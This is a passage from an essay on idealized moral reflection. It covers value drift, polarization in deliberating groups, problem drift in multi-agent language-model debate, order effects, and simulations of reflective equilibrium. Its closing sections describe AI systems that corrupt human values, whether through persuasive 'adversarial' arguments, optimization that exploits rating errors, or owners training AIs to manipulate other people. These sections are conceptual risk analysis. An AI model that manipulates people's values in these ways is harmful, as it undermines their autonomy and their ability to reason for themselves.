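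Some values do seem more arbitrary than others, however. If a cosmic ray hit someone's brain and left her with a passion for triangular buildings, most of us would not treat this as one of her deepest commitments. An opinion she formed at random about a situation she could not really picture is more like that passion than like her love for her children. People also seem to value things as they picture them, so when a situation is too strange to picture, there may be no judgment to get right or wrong. The person deliberating would then have to make up an answer, and a hundred copies of her might make up a hundred different ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single answer, even if none of the copies has made a mistake.

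Even if people can recognise the situations in which their values misfire, their values as a whole may not be fine, because they may recognise the misfire only afterwards. If they can't recognise it themselves, the problem may still be fixable, because someone else may notice it. For example, gamblers often know that they have a problem, and their families usually knew before they did.

People also disagree about where the pull comes from. On one view, reflection causes the drift and gut instinct corrects it, because a person instinctively rejects a grand theory with a monstrous conclusion. In the model, reflection then supplies e and instinct supplies ρ. On the opposite view, instinct is reliable only in familiar situations, so reflection has to correct errors in unfamiliar ones. Instinct has the advantage of being hard to change by argument, but it can change in other ways. Medical students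 who feel faint at their first operation are usually fine by their twentieth, and a person who thought about atrocities every day for a century might lose her revulsion in the same way. And when instinct and reflection are both biased toward the conclusion she wants, neither corrects the other.

Shah agreed that these problems were real and neglected but disagreed about the remedy. In many cases he would trust real people with "skin in the game" over idealized people who reason about the same circumstances from a safe distance. This makes sense if facing consequences keeps people from drifting too far, because an imaginary deliberator never has to live with a bad answer. Letting her leave the safe setting when she feels ready helps only if she can still recognize that she needs to, and enough drift may take away that ability.

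### What happens when people deliberate in groups

Experiments on real deliberation can at least show whether talk tends to move people in some direction. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 Colorado citizens for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), with some groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Every group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

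The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Psychologists call it group polarization when a group moves further in the direction it already favoured. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the discussions made views within each group less diverse and widened the division between the two cities.

Members of a group were pulled toward one another's views, while the group as a whole moved toward an extreme. They could easily mistake this for progress, because they had talked the issue through, their disagreements had faded, and their conclusion seemed firmer than before. Someone in Boulder would have had to compare conclusions with someone in Colorado Springs to notice that anything was wrong.

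Sunstein (2009) makes a much stronger claim about groups that separate themselves from everyone else. Since they can discredit whatever outsiders think, "nothing will disturb the process of polarization" as the members go on talking. He says that terrorist networks often operate this way. This is the first toy model with a lean. The Colorado experiment gives it some support, but that experiment compared people's views before and after their discussions, so it doesn't show whether a tenth discussion would have moved them as far as the first. A group might simply run out of new arguments. Still, continued polarization is a possible problem with proposals that protect deliberators from outside influence. A small, supportive community with no outsiders is a good defence against manipulators, but it also resembles the like-minded groups in Boulder, with outside views shut out.

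In Colorado, the direction in which a group moved depended on where it started. Mock juries provide evidence that groups can also lean in one direction regardless of where they start. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total, and compared each jury's award with the amounts its members had favored just before deliberating. The jury's award was systematically higher than its median member's figure. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favors arguments for higher awards.

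The lean acts only once in a real jury, which stops at its verdict, but it could act repeatedly in a long deliberation. If each round raised the figure by 10 percent (an invented number), fifty rounds would multiply it by about 117. The jurors may have had good reasons to go higher. For example, the discussion may have reminded them of injuries they had overlooked. We have no independent way to check how much a broken back is worth, so the comparison with the median shows that deliberation moves people, but not whether it moves them closer to the right sum.

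Other designs have the opposite effect. In a deliberative poll, organizers recruit a sample that resembles the whole population and give everyone balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and prepare questions for experts. The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues held one called *America in One Room* in 2019. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major political issues, and a control group answered the same survey questions without attending. The participants became less polarized on policy and felt less hostile toward the other party.

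The two kinds of experiment don't really contradict each other, since the Colorado groups were like-minded and Fishkin's were mixed. But the deliberative poll changed several things at once, and the briefing materials or the moderators could have mattered as much as the mixing. Discussion itself may have had less effect than it seems, because participants also read and think about the issues once they know they are going. Organisers can test for this by having half the participants discuss issue A first and the other half issue B, and surveying everyone before they switch. At that point both halves have had the same invitation, trip and reading, so any difference between them on issue A comes from having discussed it.

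For an ideal judge, the lean and the pull depend heavily on whom she talks to and what she reads, and the definition of the ideal judge leaves both open. A process that moderates people's views can also make those views worse. In a slave-owning society, deliberating with a fair cross-section of voters might well have drawn abolitionists toward the middle.

### Drift between language models

Language models can talk to one another for much longer than volunteers will, and their answers to some tasks can be checked against a key. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as such conversations go on. They used "multi-agent debate", in which several copies of a model discuss a problem and try to produce a good answer together. This has little in common with AI safety via debate, because there is no judge and no copy wins by exposing another's mistake.

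In each discussion, three agents played different experts, such as a lawyer, and talked for seven turns. The main results come from Llama 3.1 70B, with the agents voting on a solution at each turn. In this version, they could see the previous turn and the solution they had last voted for, but no earlier part of the discussion. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two turns, so most of the seven turns came after the discussion had apparently settled.

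Becker and colleagues score the current answer after every turn and subtract the previous turn's score. When these differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the first. They call a negative total problem drift.

| Task | Better after seven turns | Worse after seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Summaries | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Following detailed instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% |
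| Ethics questions | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Difficult science questions | 8.1% | 8.7% |

Discussions got worse more often than they got better on all ten tasks in the study, including the five not listed here. This pattern could arise without any bias in the agents. If a translation is already good, even random changes will mostly make it worse. The figures for translation and summaries probably also exaggerate the damage, because the scoring method compares the agents' text with a reference text and any drop in score counts, however small. A harmless rewording can therefore count as a decline.

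How answers went wrong depended on the task. In translation and summarising, agents kept proposing small changes of wording, and the small losses accumulated. In the multiple-choice discussions that went wrong, agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. In one example from Becker and colleagues, an agent playing an English instructor makes a logical error and the others accept it without question. Only the gradual losses resemble the kind of drift that matters in a long deliberation, because a sudden switch is a plain mistake that someone could notice at the time.

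The ethics questions are the closest to the ideal judge's work. Of 1,053 discussions, 761 began with the right answer, and 86 of those (about 11%) lost it. The other 292 began with a wrong answer, and 60 of those (about 21%) ended with the right one. A wrong answer was therefore more likely to be corrected than a right answer was to be lost, and the number of right answers fell only because so many more discussions began with one. If the same rates held for one block of seven turns after another, the share of right answers would fall from 72% and level off at about 65%. The model with a pull levels off in the same way. The rates probably wouldn't hold, though, because the questions still answered wrongly are likely to be the harder ones.

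Discussions that had drifted often failed to recover. Only 9% returned to their earlier quality in translation, compared with 45% on the ethics questions. Eight human experts read 170 drifting discussions and found that the most common problem was a lack of progress (35% of cases), followed by low-quality feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%). The agents had often run out of useful things to say but kept going. This may be the most relevant finding for a judge with unlimited time, who would spend most of her deliberation with nothing useful left to add. It also gives a reason to doubt that running a deliberation for longer is safer.

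Becker and colleagues also found problem drift with a smaller model, Qwen2, and when the agents edited a shared draft instead of voting, so the result is not specific to one model or one way of reaching decisions. They mention work led by Microsoft and Salesforce, also from 2025, in which many language models did worse when a task stretched over several turns. But Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 date from 2024 and are far weaker than the systems of 2026, which may drift less or in ways that are harder to score. On all of these tasks, drift means losing track of a problem that stays the same, and none of them measures whether an agent's values have changed.

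### From a weekend to a thousand years

Seven turns are a very small part of a deliberation that is supposed to last for centuries, and in the toy models such a short run reveals little about whether there is a pull. After seven steps, the typical distance from the start is 0.0265 without a pull and 0.0257 with one, a difference of about 3%, which no ordinary experiment would detect. After 100 steps, the distances are 0.10 and 0.066. After 10,000, they are 1 and 0.07, so by then the distance depends almost entirely on whether there is a pull.

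A short study can still detect a lean if it has enough participants, because the random parts of their movements average out. A study of 500 juries can therefore find one after a single round of talk. But it can't show whether the lean would continue, fade as the arguments became familiar, or meet resistance once people had moved far enough to feel uncomfortable.

How much we can learn from a weekend also depends on what counts as a step. If every remark she hears is a step, a weekend might contain several hundred, and a strong pull would have time to appear. But some of the most plausible pulls take much longer. People regret things years later, or change their minds when they have children. A weekend is too short for these changes to appear, and a simulation might also miss them if it left out ageing and family life as distractions.

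The history of moral opinion, which has moved a long way on slavery and on who may vote, is the closest thing we have to centuries of deliberation. It is a poor substitute for one person thinking, because younger people with different views replaced older ones, and wars and economic changes affected what people believed alongside any arguments they heard. Most people now see the abolition of slavery as learning, and they are surely right. But they judge it by values that came out of the same history, and people whose values had drifted would also approve of the result.

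## How the order of considerations changes the conclusion

A person could avoid drift and make no mistakes, and her conclusions could still depend on chance. At nineteen, a new friend lends her a book by Seneca. She likes it, reads more Stoics, befriends other people who read them, and by forty she thinks that most suffering comes from wanting the wrong things. If the friend had lent her a book about factory farming, she might have spent those years trying to end factory farming.

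The order of reading can affect the ideal judge's conclusion even though she eventually reads every book, because she reads the second book with whatever standards she holds after the first. Full information guarantees only that she considers every input at some point. Whether an input's position in the sequence affects the endpoint depends on F, the rule by which she changes her mind.

### A rule for which order cannot matter

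Bayesian conditioning is the standard mathematical rule for learning from evidence. A person who follows it starts with odds on a hypothesis H, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. When she learns something, she multiplies those odds by how much more likely it would be if H were true than if H were false. After two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2,

new odds = old odds × P(E1 | H)/P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | H and E1)/P(E2 | not H and E1)

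The two fractions multiply out to P(E1 and E2 | H)/P(E1 and E2 | not H). Since "E1 and E2" means the same as "E2 and E1", she gets the same result in either order.

This holds even when one piece of evidence makes the other count for less. Suppose she thinks the odds are 1 to 3 that the passport office will close next week, and then two news sites report that it will. Either report alone would multiply her odds by 5. But the sites often copy each other, so the two reports together multiply her odds by only 6. Whichever report she reads first multiplies them by 5, and the other multiplies them by 1.2. She ends up at odds of 2 to 1 in either order.

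For a reader to reach the same conclusion whichever order she reads in, she has to see the same evidence each time, remember all of it, and have thought of every hypothesis beforehand. She also has to know in advance how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and not let her reading change those estimates.

Even then, conditioning is only a small part of what an ideal judge does. A perfect Bayesian already knows everything that follows logically from her beliefs, so an argument that contains no new facts cannot change her beliefs. Real people often change their minds because of such arguments, and moral philosophy consists largely of them. Conditioning also changes what a person believes without changing what she wants for its own sake.

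One could extend the rule to values by treating moral uncertainty as uncertainty about a fact. This may work if there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. But if the right answer is whatever she would conclude after long reflection, then she is uncertain about where her own deliberation would lead. When that depends on the order in which she considers things, there is no single fact for her to gather evidence about.

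### Two ways of taking advice

Under many simple rules for changing one's mind, the conclusion does depend on the order of the arguments. Some of these rules give more weight to the earliest arguments, and others to the latest. Let x be how much the person thinks she owes to a distant stranger, on a scale where 0 is nothing and 1 is as much as she owes her own child. She starts at 0.5. A demanding author argues for 0.9 and a lenient one for 0.1.

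Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 on a scale where higher numbers mean a more demanding view, and she moves halfway toward each author she reads. One author is at 0.9 and the other is at 0.1. If she reads the more demanding author first, she moves up to 0.7 and then down to 0.4. If she reads them in the other order, she moves down to 0.3 and then up to 0.6. The author she reads last has more influence, as the last speaker in a debate might.

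Now suppose she does the same, except that she dismisses anyone whose view is more than 0.5 away from hers. If she reads the demanding author first, she again goes up to 0.7. The lenient author is now 0.6 away, so she ignores him and stays at 0.7. If she reads the lenient author first, she ends at 0.3. This time the author she reads first has all the influence.

The two rules also respond differently to more time. The table shows what happens if she keeps rereading the two books in turn.

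| | Demanding author first | Lenient author first |
|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway, reads each book once | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Moves halfway, rereads forever | Alternates between 0.63 and 0.37 | Alternates between 0.63 and 0.37 |
| Dismisses distant views, reads each book once | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dismisses distant views, rereads forever | Approaches 0.9 | Approaches 0.1 |

When she moves halfway toward the view in each book she reads, each reading halves the influence of everything before it. After ten readings, her original opinion makes up only about a thousandth of her view, but her view never settles. When she dismisses distant views, she does settle, but where she settles depends on which book she opened first, and rereading the other one a million times doesn't change it.

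The crank rule is exaggerated, but people do use what they already believe to decide which arguments to take seriously and what to read next. Suppose a reader has finished one Stoic book and one utilitarian book, and there is no limit to how many more of each she could read. She picks each new book at random, and the chance that it comes from a given school equals that school's share of the books she has already read. If her first pick is Stoic, the chance that her second is Stoic rises from one half to two thirds.

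This process is called a Pólya urn in probability theory. The Stoic share of her reading eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and her early picks influence that value most. There is a 20% chance that one school ends up with at least 90% of her reading. She still reads infinitely many books from both schools, and if she takes each school's books in order, she eventually reads them all. If her opinions follow the mixture of what she has read, two copies of her could read the same infinite library and end up with very different philosophies.

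### Keeping earlier commitments

The order in which a person considers propositions can change her conclusions even if she reasons carefully, ignores nobody and never changes her mind about how plausible anything is. The philosopher Christian List shows how in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002). In his model, a person starts with a disposition on each of several propositions, meaning the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. She then considers them one at a time. If her earlier decisions imply that a proposition is true or false, she accepts what they imply. Otherwise, she follows her disposition. List calls this rule giving priority to the past.

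The beliefs about the drowning child and the expensive suit make a good example. Suppose she is inclined to accept

- a: it is wrong to let a child drown in front of her to save the suit;
- if a, then b: if that is wrong, it is also wrong to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child;
- not b: it is fine to buy the suit.

Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. She accepts the first two she considers because they conflict with nothing she has already accepted, and she must then reject the third. There are six possible orders and three possible endpoints, and two orders lead to each endpoint.

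| Considered last | Where she ends up |
|---|---|
| "It is fine to buy the suit" | She must save the drowning child, and she must not buy the suit |
| "If a, then b" | She must save the drowning child, but she may buy the suit |
| "It is wrong to let the child drown" | She may buy the suit, and she may let the child drown |

In one pair of orders, the deliberator becomes a demanding altruist. In another, she keeps her ordinary opinions and decides that the two cases differ after all. In the last, she becomes rather frightening. She has the same dispositions each time and makes no logical errors.

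In one of List's examples, a person considers whether compulsory national service is justifiable. He is inclined to think that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that if so, national service is not justifiable. He is also inclined to think that national service reduces youth crime, that it is justifiable if it does, and that it is in fact justifiable. If he considers freedom first, he rejects national service and then denies that reducing crime would justify it. If he considers crime first, he accepts national service and then denies that young people should be free to plan their lives after school.

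List proves that considering propositions in different orders can lead a person to opposite conclusions about one of them if, and only if, her initial dispositions cannot all be true together. The "only if" part holds because she accepts only what she was disposed to accept or what follows from it. If her dispositions are consistent, everything she accepts in any order follows from the same consistent set of propositions, so two orders cannot lead to contradictory conclusions. Order can still affect whether she accepts a proposition at all if she has not drawn out the implications of what she believes. For example, if she is disposed to accept a and "if a, then b" but has no inclination toward b, she will accept b when she considers it last but not when she considers it first.

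For an individual, the remedy is therefore to have consistent views and accept everything they imply. List adds that whether real people manage this is an empirical question. An ideal judge cannot start this way, though, because she starts as the actual person, with all that person's conflicting views. If she had already resolved those conflicts, she would hardly need to deliberate.

The order of votes can change a group's conclusions even when each member's views are consistent. In another of List's examples, three members of a government decide by majority vote. They all oppose a tax increase, and they all agree that more spending on education, health care and defence together would require one. Each favours more spending on a different two of the three. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out an increase, approve more spending on education and health care, and then have to refuse it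 for defence. If they vote on spending first, each increase passes by two votes to one, which commits the government to a tax increase that every member opposes.

Each member's views are consistent, and changing the voting rule would not solve the problem in general. List shows that no method of combining members' views one proposition at a time can guarantee the same result in every order if it treats members equally, allows them any consistent views and always produces a complete set of decisions. This matters for designs that surround the ideal judge with a community, because even flawless reasoners could collectively reach different conclusions depending on the order of the agenda. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore influence the outcome without changing anyone's mind about any item.

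### Order effects in philosophers

The same mechanism may explain why rewording a problem often changes what people choose, which psychologists call a framing effect. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, suppose that a person considers some background propositions before the one she has to decide. A different description of the problem can bring up those propositions in a different order.

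People's moral judgments depend on the order in which they consider cases, and training in philosophy does not seem to prevent this. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, varying the order of hypothetical cases. The cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means to an end as worse than harm as a side effect; the difference between acting and failing to act; and moral luck, where two people behave identically but only one of them causes harm. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

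The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This seems more worrying than the shifts in their verdicts on cases, because a principle can affect later judgments on other subjects. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may feel that consistency requires her to condemn diverting the trolley too. If she then adopts a principle to explain both verdicts, she may apply it to questions about medicine or war, even after she has forgotten the cases that led her to it.

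In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects in philosophers no smaller than those in other academics. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who were familiar with the trolley problem, reported a stable opinion about it, or reported expertise.

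This is good evidence that a little reflection does not remove order effects, and that people cannot easily tell when their own opinions are stable. It is much weaker evidence about an ideal judge, because the participants paused during a survey rather than thinking for a year, and they answered each case once, without going back and forth until their views fitted together. If they had done so, they might have converged, or they might have built different philosophies to defend their first answers.

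### If she is free to revise

List's deliberator reaches different conclusions depending on the order of considerations, partly because she is not allowed to retract a commitment. An obvious improvement is to let her revise earlier commitments when a new one conflicts with them. List mentions this alternative, priority to the present, but does not analyse it. It is easy to apply to the example of the suit and the child.

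Under the new rule, she always accepts the belief she is considering and gives up an older one if her beliefs conflict. She still needs a way to choose which one to give up. Suppose she chooses the oldest. If she considers a, then "if a, then b", then "not b", she drops a. There are still three possible endpoints, but the one she reaches now depends on which belief she considered first instead of which she considered last.

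But if she is free to revise her beliefs, she should also be free to reconsider one she has dropped. After giving up a, she thinks about the drowning child again one day and finds it as obvious as ever that she should save him. She accepts a again and drops the oldest belief she still has, "if a, then b". Later she finds that belief compelling again, so she takes it back and drops "not b". Then she takes back "not b" and drops a, which returns her to where she started, and she can repeat this cycle forever.

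Under a better rule, she would give up whichever belief she is least sure of. Suppose she is surest about the drowning child, less sure that the two cases are alike, and least sure that it is fine to buy the suit. Then she gives up her belief about the suit in all six orders and never has reason to readopt it. In this example, the order doesn't affect her conclusion if she is free to revise her earlier beliefs.

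It works only if her confidence in each belief doesn't depend on the order in which she encountered them. People tend to become surer of an opinion after they have defended it in public or organized their lives around it. If her confidence in a belief grew a little each year she held it, the beliefs she encountered early would have an advantage when the conflict appeared. Ties are another problem, since she may be equally sure of two beliefs or not know how to compare them.

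With a larger set of beliefs, she might drop one because it conflicts with a second, and later drop the second because it conflicts with a third. That removes the reason for dropping the first, but she will restore the first belief only if she remembers to reconsider it. To avoid order effects altogether, she would have to compare whole sets of beliefs at once instead of resolving conflicts one at a time.

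### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Two families of computer models differ in whether the agent has everything in view from the start or meets cases one by one.

The formal model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun belongs to the first family. The agent adjusts the theory and the commitments in turn until nothing changes. A formula scores each combination of commitments C and theory T, given the initial commitments C0:

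Z(C, T | C0) = α<sub>A</sub> A(C, T) + α<sub>S</sub> S(T) + α<sub>F</sub> F(C | C0)

A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S how much it covers with few principles, and F how close the commitments remain to the original ones. The weights α add up to 1.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) illustrates the process with trolley cases. An agent believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop it. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, she adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. She keeps her verdicts on the judge and the bridge but gives up the one on diverting the trolley.

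The agent compares all the available theories at each step, so there is no sequence of cases to reorder. Freivogel notes that the model is path-dependent only when two adjustments score equally well and it has to choose between them at random. This happens in one example with five starting commitments and two incompatible principles. Each principle accounts for three of the commitments and contradicts one, so there are two equally good endpoints, and the agent reaches one of them at random.

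When the model's designers started it from 500 random sets of commitments, 95% of the runs reached a state with the best possible score. The rest got stuck in lower-scoring states that could not be improved by changing only the theory or only the commitments. These figures measure how often the agent does well by her own standard, not how often agents who start from different views end up agreeing.

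Freivogel tested directly whether agents with different starting points come to agree. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments about seven sentences and ran the model on each from two different starting points. On 30 networks, he also tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments, for a total of 65,580 set-ups. The process increased agreement, but the agents did not all reach the same endpoint. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

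He chose the weights by searching for ones that often led to full equilibrium, so he was testing a version of the method that worked fairly well. The agents also had different starting points, which probably explain much of the remaining disagreement, rather than the order in which the agents considered things. The model is therefore fairly reassuring about a single ideal judge, whose starting point is fixed.

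The results from the second family are bleaker. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated ten agents who classify cases one at a time. A case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as YYYN. Each agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how much another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. For some cases, the agent also has an intuition about whether to accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

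Small choices can have large consequences. In one example, an agent's central case is YYYN, and she accepts any case that differs from it in at most one place. She then meets NYYY, which differs in two places but which she finds intuitively acceptable. To accept it, she can make either NYYN or YYYY her new central case, and nothing favours one over the other. If she later meets NNYN, she will accept it if she chose NYYN and reject it if she chose YYYY.

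When the ten agents began with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They converged more when they all began with the same rule, but they still tended to spread out, and they spread further the more intuitions they had, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule was another chance to diverge. Meeting the cases in different orders made them diverge more. The agents came close to a single equilibrium only when they shared nearly everything, including the starting rule, the order of the cases, a preferred way of resolving conflicts and a ranking of which features mattered most.

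Ten agents with the same starting rule are a reasonable stand-in for ten copies of one person, so this result bears directly on the ideal judge. But some of the divergence comes from chance rather than the order, because even agents with a preferred way of resolving conflicts usually departed from it occasionally. Two copies who read the same cases in the same order could still diverge.

A more important feature of the design is that an agent who has accepted or rejected a case can never reopen it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this simplification because it guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium, and they argue that less idealized agents would find agreement harder. This is not clear, because the simplification also gives priority to the past, which caused the trouble in List's model. Agents who could revisit old verdicts might reverse some that depended on the order of the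 cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter themselves suspect that agents who talked to each other would agree more often.

They also point out that agents who can put off or reconsider cases indefinitely may never reach an equilibrium, while forcing each of them to finish makes them less likely to finish in the same place. The same trade-off appeared on a small scale in the example of the suit and the child, where keeping old commitments led to three endpoints and dropping the oldest led to an endless cycle.

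A human with unlimited time would fall somewhere between the two families. She could reopen any question, but she could not compare every possible ethical theory at once. A much larger mind might be able to, but it would have a weaker claim to speak for her.

### Living with several endpoints

Order effects may be less serious for an ideal judge than these models suggest, because she has so long to deliberate. Reading about the bridge might change a philosopher's answer today but have no effect on it a month later, and under the halfway rule the influence of every early consideration fades. Whether it fades for people probably depends on what the early experience changed. The effect of a passing mood or a vivid example should wear off, but a principle, a circle of friends or a habit of dismissing certain authors could last, because it keeps affecting how a person responds to everything else.

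The views a person could reach by deliberating in different orders might still agree about a great deal. In List's model, the order of considerations can reverse her view on a question only if her initial dispositions conflict about it. Running the deliberation in several orders could show where the resulting views agree. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines a similar test, in which a person uses emulations of her brain to learn what she would value if she had read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after LessWrong instead of before it.

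When the endpoints disagree, taking the majority view on each question can produce an inconsistent set of beliefs. In the example of the suit and the child, two of the three endpoints accept that it is wrong to let the child drown, two accept that the cases are alike, and two accept that it is fine to buy the suit. Together, these majority views are the same inconsistent beliefs she started with.

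Some variation seems harmless. A person raised in another town would have loved that town instead, and nobody thinks less of her affection for her own. Some moral questions may resemble conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, where the right answer depends on what other people do. A comment collected with *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests this as another source of multiple equilibria. Whether to permit factory farming is harder to treat this way. If a judge would approve of it after reading a set of books in one order and condemn it after reading them in reverse, calling both verdicts correct seems like giving up on the question.

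There is also an argument that a person should reflect and accept whatever she concludes, whether or not different ways of reflecting would lead her to the same conclusion. If nearly all of them would, she would presumably want to reach that conclusion. If they would lead her to many different conclusions and none is better than another, she loses nothing by accepting the one she reaches.

This makes sense for someone who has few settled opinions. But suppose someone has spent twenty years trying to abolish factory farms and has thought hard about why. Some orders of reading would leave her no longer caring about the animals. By her present values that would be a loss, and no smaller a loss because other orders would have preserved her concern. She might reasonably reflect only on questions where she feels unsure, or prefer procedures that are unlikely to change her most basic commitments.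 Either choice narrows the range of endpoints by protecting the opinions she already has, including any that are wrong.

The purpose of the endpoint also affects how much indeterminacy is tolerable. A person deciding how to live can choose among several good lives, and she may think that any of her reflective selves would run her affairs better than she does now. Indeterminacy is a bigger problem for someone who wants to use the endpoint to define the right answer to a question. If different orders of considerations lead to different answers, that person has to specify which order counts or accept that the question has no single right answer.

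### When to stop a deliberation that goes in circles

*A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* also raises the possibility that a person has no final equilibrium. Her conclusions might keep moving among several groups of views as she revisits old arguments. The comment suggests that it is more accurate to speak of a set of eventual equilibria, which could be empty.

When a deliberation never settles, the answer depends on when it stops. The person who keeps rereading the demanding author and the lenient one alternates between thinking she owes a stranger 0.63 and 0.37 of what she owes her own child. Whether she concludes that she owes the stranger more than half therefore depends on whether she stops after a million readings or a million and one. The person who keeps dropping and recovering her beliefs about the suit and the child has three possible answers, one for each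 step of the cycle.

Averaging over time gives a definite value of 0.5 for the two authors, but this leaves her exactly undecided. For the suit and the child, averaging fails in the same way as the majority vote, because she holds each of the three beliefs two thirds of the time, and so the views she holds most of the time contradict one another.

Both of these cycles are regular, so anyone who watched for a while would notice them, but a cycle that keeps slowing down could be missed. Suppose she holds one view for a year, the opposite view for two years, the first again for four, the opposite for eight, and so on, doubling each time. Averaging her views over time doesn't produce a stable answer, because the share of time she has spent on the first view keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

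Waiting for her view to stabilize doesn't help either, because the view she ends with depends on how long it has to stay stable. If she stops after a thousand years without a change, she stops during the 1,024-year spell, while she holds the first view. If the requirement is two thousand years, she stops during the 2,048-year spell, while she holds the opposite view, and if it is four thousand, she stops on the first view again. Each spell is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so she always changes her mind after the longest period of stability she has had so far.

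## How an argument or an agent can capture a deliberation

An argument can capture a deliberation in a single step, whereas drift takes thousands. Someone whose opinions go in circles might hear an argument so convincing that she never changes her mind again. To an onlooker, her deliberation would seem to have succeeded, and it might have. But if the argument convinced her for some reason other than its merit, her deliberation was hijacked. Hijacking becomes capture when she judges every later argument by standards she took from the bad one.

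### Arguments as adversarial examples

Wei Dai compared human values with machine learning to argue that people's judgments fail in unfamiliar situations. A harsher version of the comparison involves adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has searched for because the program mishandles them, rather than inputs it receives by bad luck, as in a distributional shift. An attacker can fool an image classifier without knowing why it fails, by trying many small changes to a photograph and keeping the ones that push the program toward the wrong label.

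The equivalent for human reasoning would be a wrong argument that almost everyone finds convincing. Nobody knows how many such arguments exist, because people have thought of only a tiny fraction of all possible arguments. But a search that keeps whatever persuades people will favor true arguments only as far as truth helps to persuade. The success of cults and conspiracy theories suggests that people have already found some weaknesses in human reasoning by trial and error. Some ineffective charities may be a milder example, since a touching photograph can satisfy a donor's sense of how much good she is doing, whether or not her money does any.

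Intuition and explicit reasoning can still check each other, but people have mostly used this defence against arguments from other people, and a more powerful search might find arguments that fool both at once. In image classification, a picture that fools one neural network often fools others with a different design, so letting several vote doesn't help much. Programs that work in very different ways seem harder to fool with the same picture, but it is unclear whether a person's intuition and reasoning differ enough to give similar protection.

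### An AI that means well

Such a search can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose people ask a helpful AI to find out what they would most like. It considers a million possible futures and recommends the one they would rate highest. This is very close to what the attacker does with the photograph.

Suppose each future's rating is its real value to the people plus an error, and the values and errors follow independent bell curves. If the errors have the same spread as the real values, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical future is error. If the errors have three times the spread, nine tenths of the lead is error. The winner is still better than average in this model, so the search does some good. But if a few futures have enormous errors, a large enough search will find them, and the winner may be barely better than a typical future.

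An AI could also give people new powers so quickly that their moral thinking can't keep up, or offer them entertainment far more addictive than today's video games and social media. If they asked for help with a moral question, it could sincerely produce a wrong argument that none of them could resist. People would invent some of these things without AI. The worry is that AI will speed up invention much more than learning how to live with the results.

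An AI that shares a person's values, including her wish not to be corrupted, may still not know how to avoid corrupting her, even if it is cleverer than she is and sees the danger. When it can't settle a question alone, it has to explain the question to her, and the explanation might change her values. It can do very little for her without taking that risk, but if it takes the risk freely, it may corrupt her while trying hard not to. Some owners also won't care about the danger, and an AI that is faithful to them may not care either.

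### Manipulation on purpose

In a world with many AIs working for different owners, each owner could gain by making other people want what suits him, even if they lost more than he gained. An owner who attempts this has an easier job than those defending against it, because he can check whether his target has accepted the new values and train an AI to get better at producing that result. The defender's AI has to block manipulation while letting useful arguments through, and nobody can say exactly how the two differ. It could cut off all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them, but then the person it protects could no longer learn from anyone.

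The contest also favours people who are sure of themselves. Someone who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, and by his own standards he loses nothing. Someone who thinks she might be wrong can't do this, because the blocked messages might include the one she needs. Over time, people would tend to move from doubt to certainty and not back, whoever had the better arguments.

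Even unsuccessful manipulation can damage a deliberation. If Alice can't tell whether Bob is reasoning with her or manipulating her, she has to discount whatever he says. Small groups who trust one another could still think together, but they would struggle to share their conclusions with anyone else.

Even in a sealed environment with no rivals, an ideal judge with all the world's knowledge has access to everything manipulators have ever written.

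### How far the comparison goes

One can accept most of this and still doubt that the comparison with machine learning is very useful. People do behave badly on some inputs, and deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But the details of the problem and the available remedies differ. An engineer can attack a classifier a million times, retrain it on the attacks that succeeded and restore the old version if something goes wrong, but nobody can do this with a living person. People are more likely to benefit from better institutions and from learning which pressures corrupt values.

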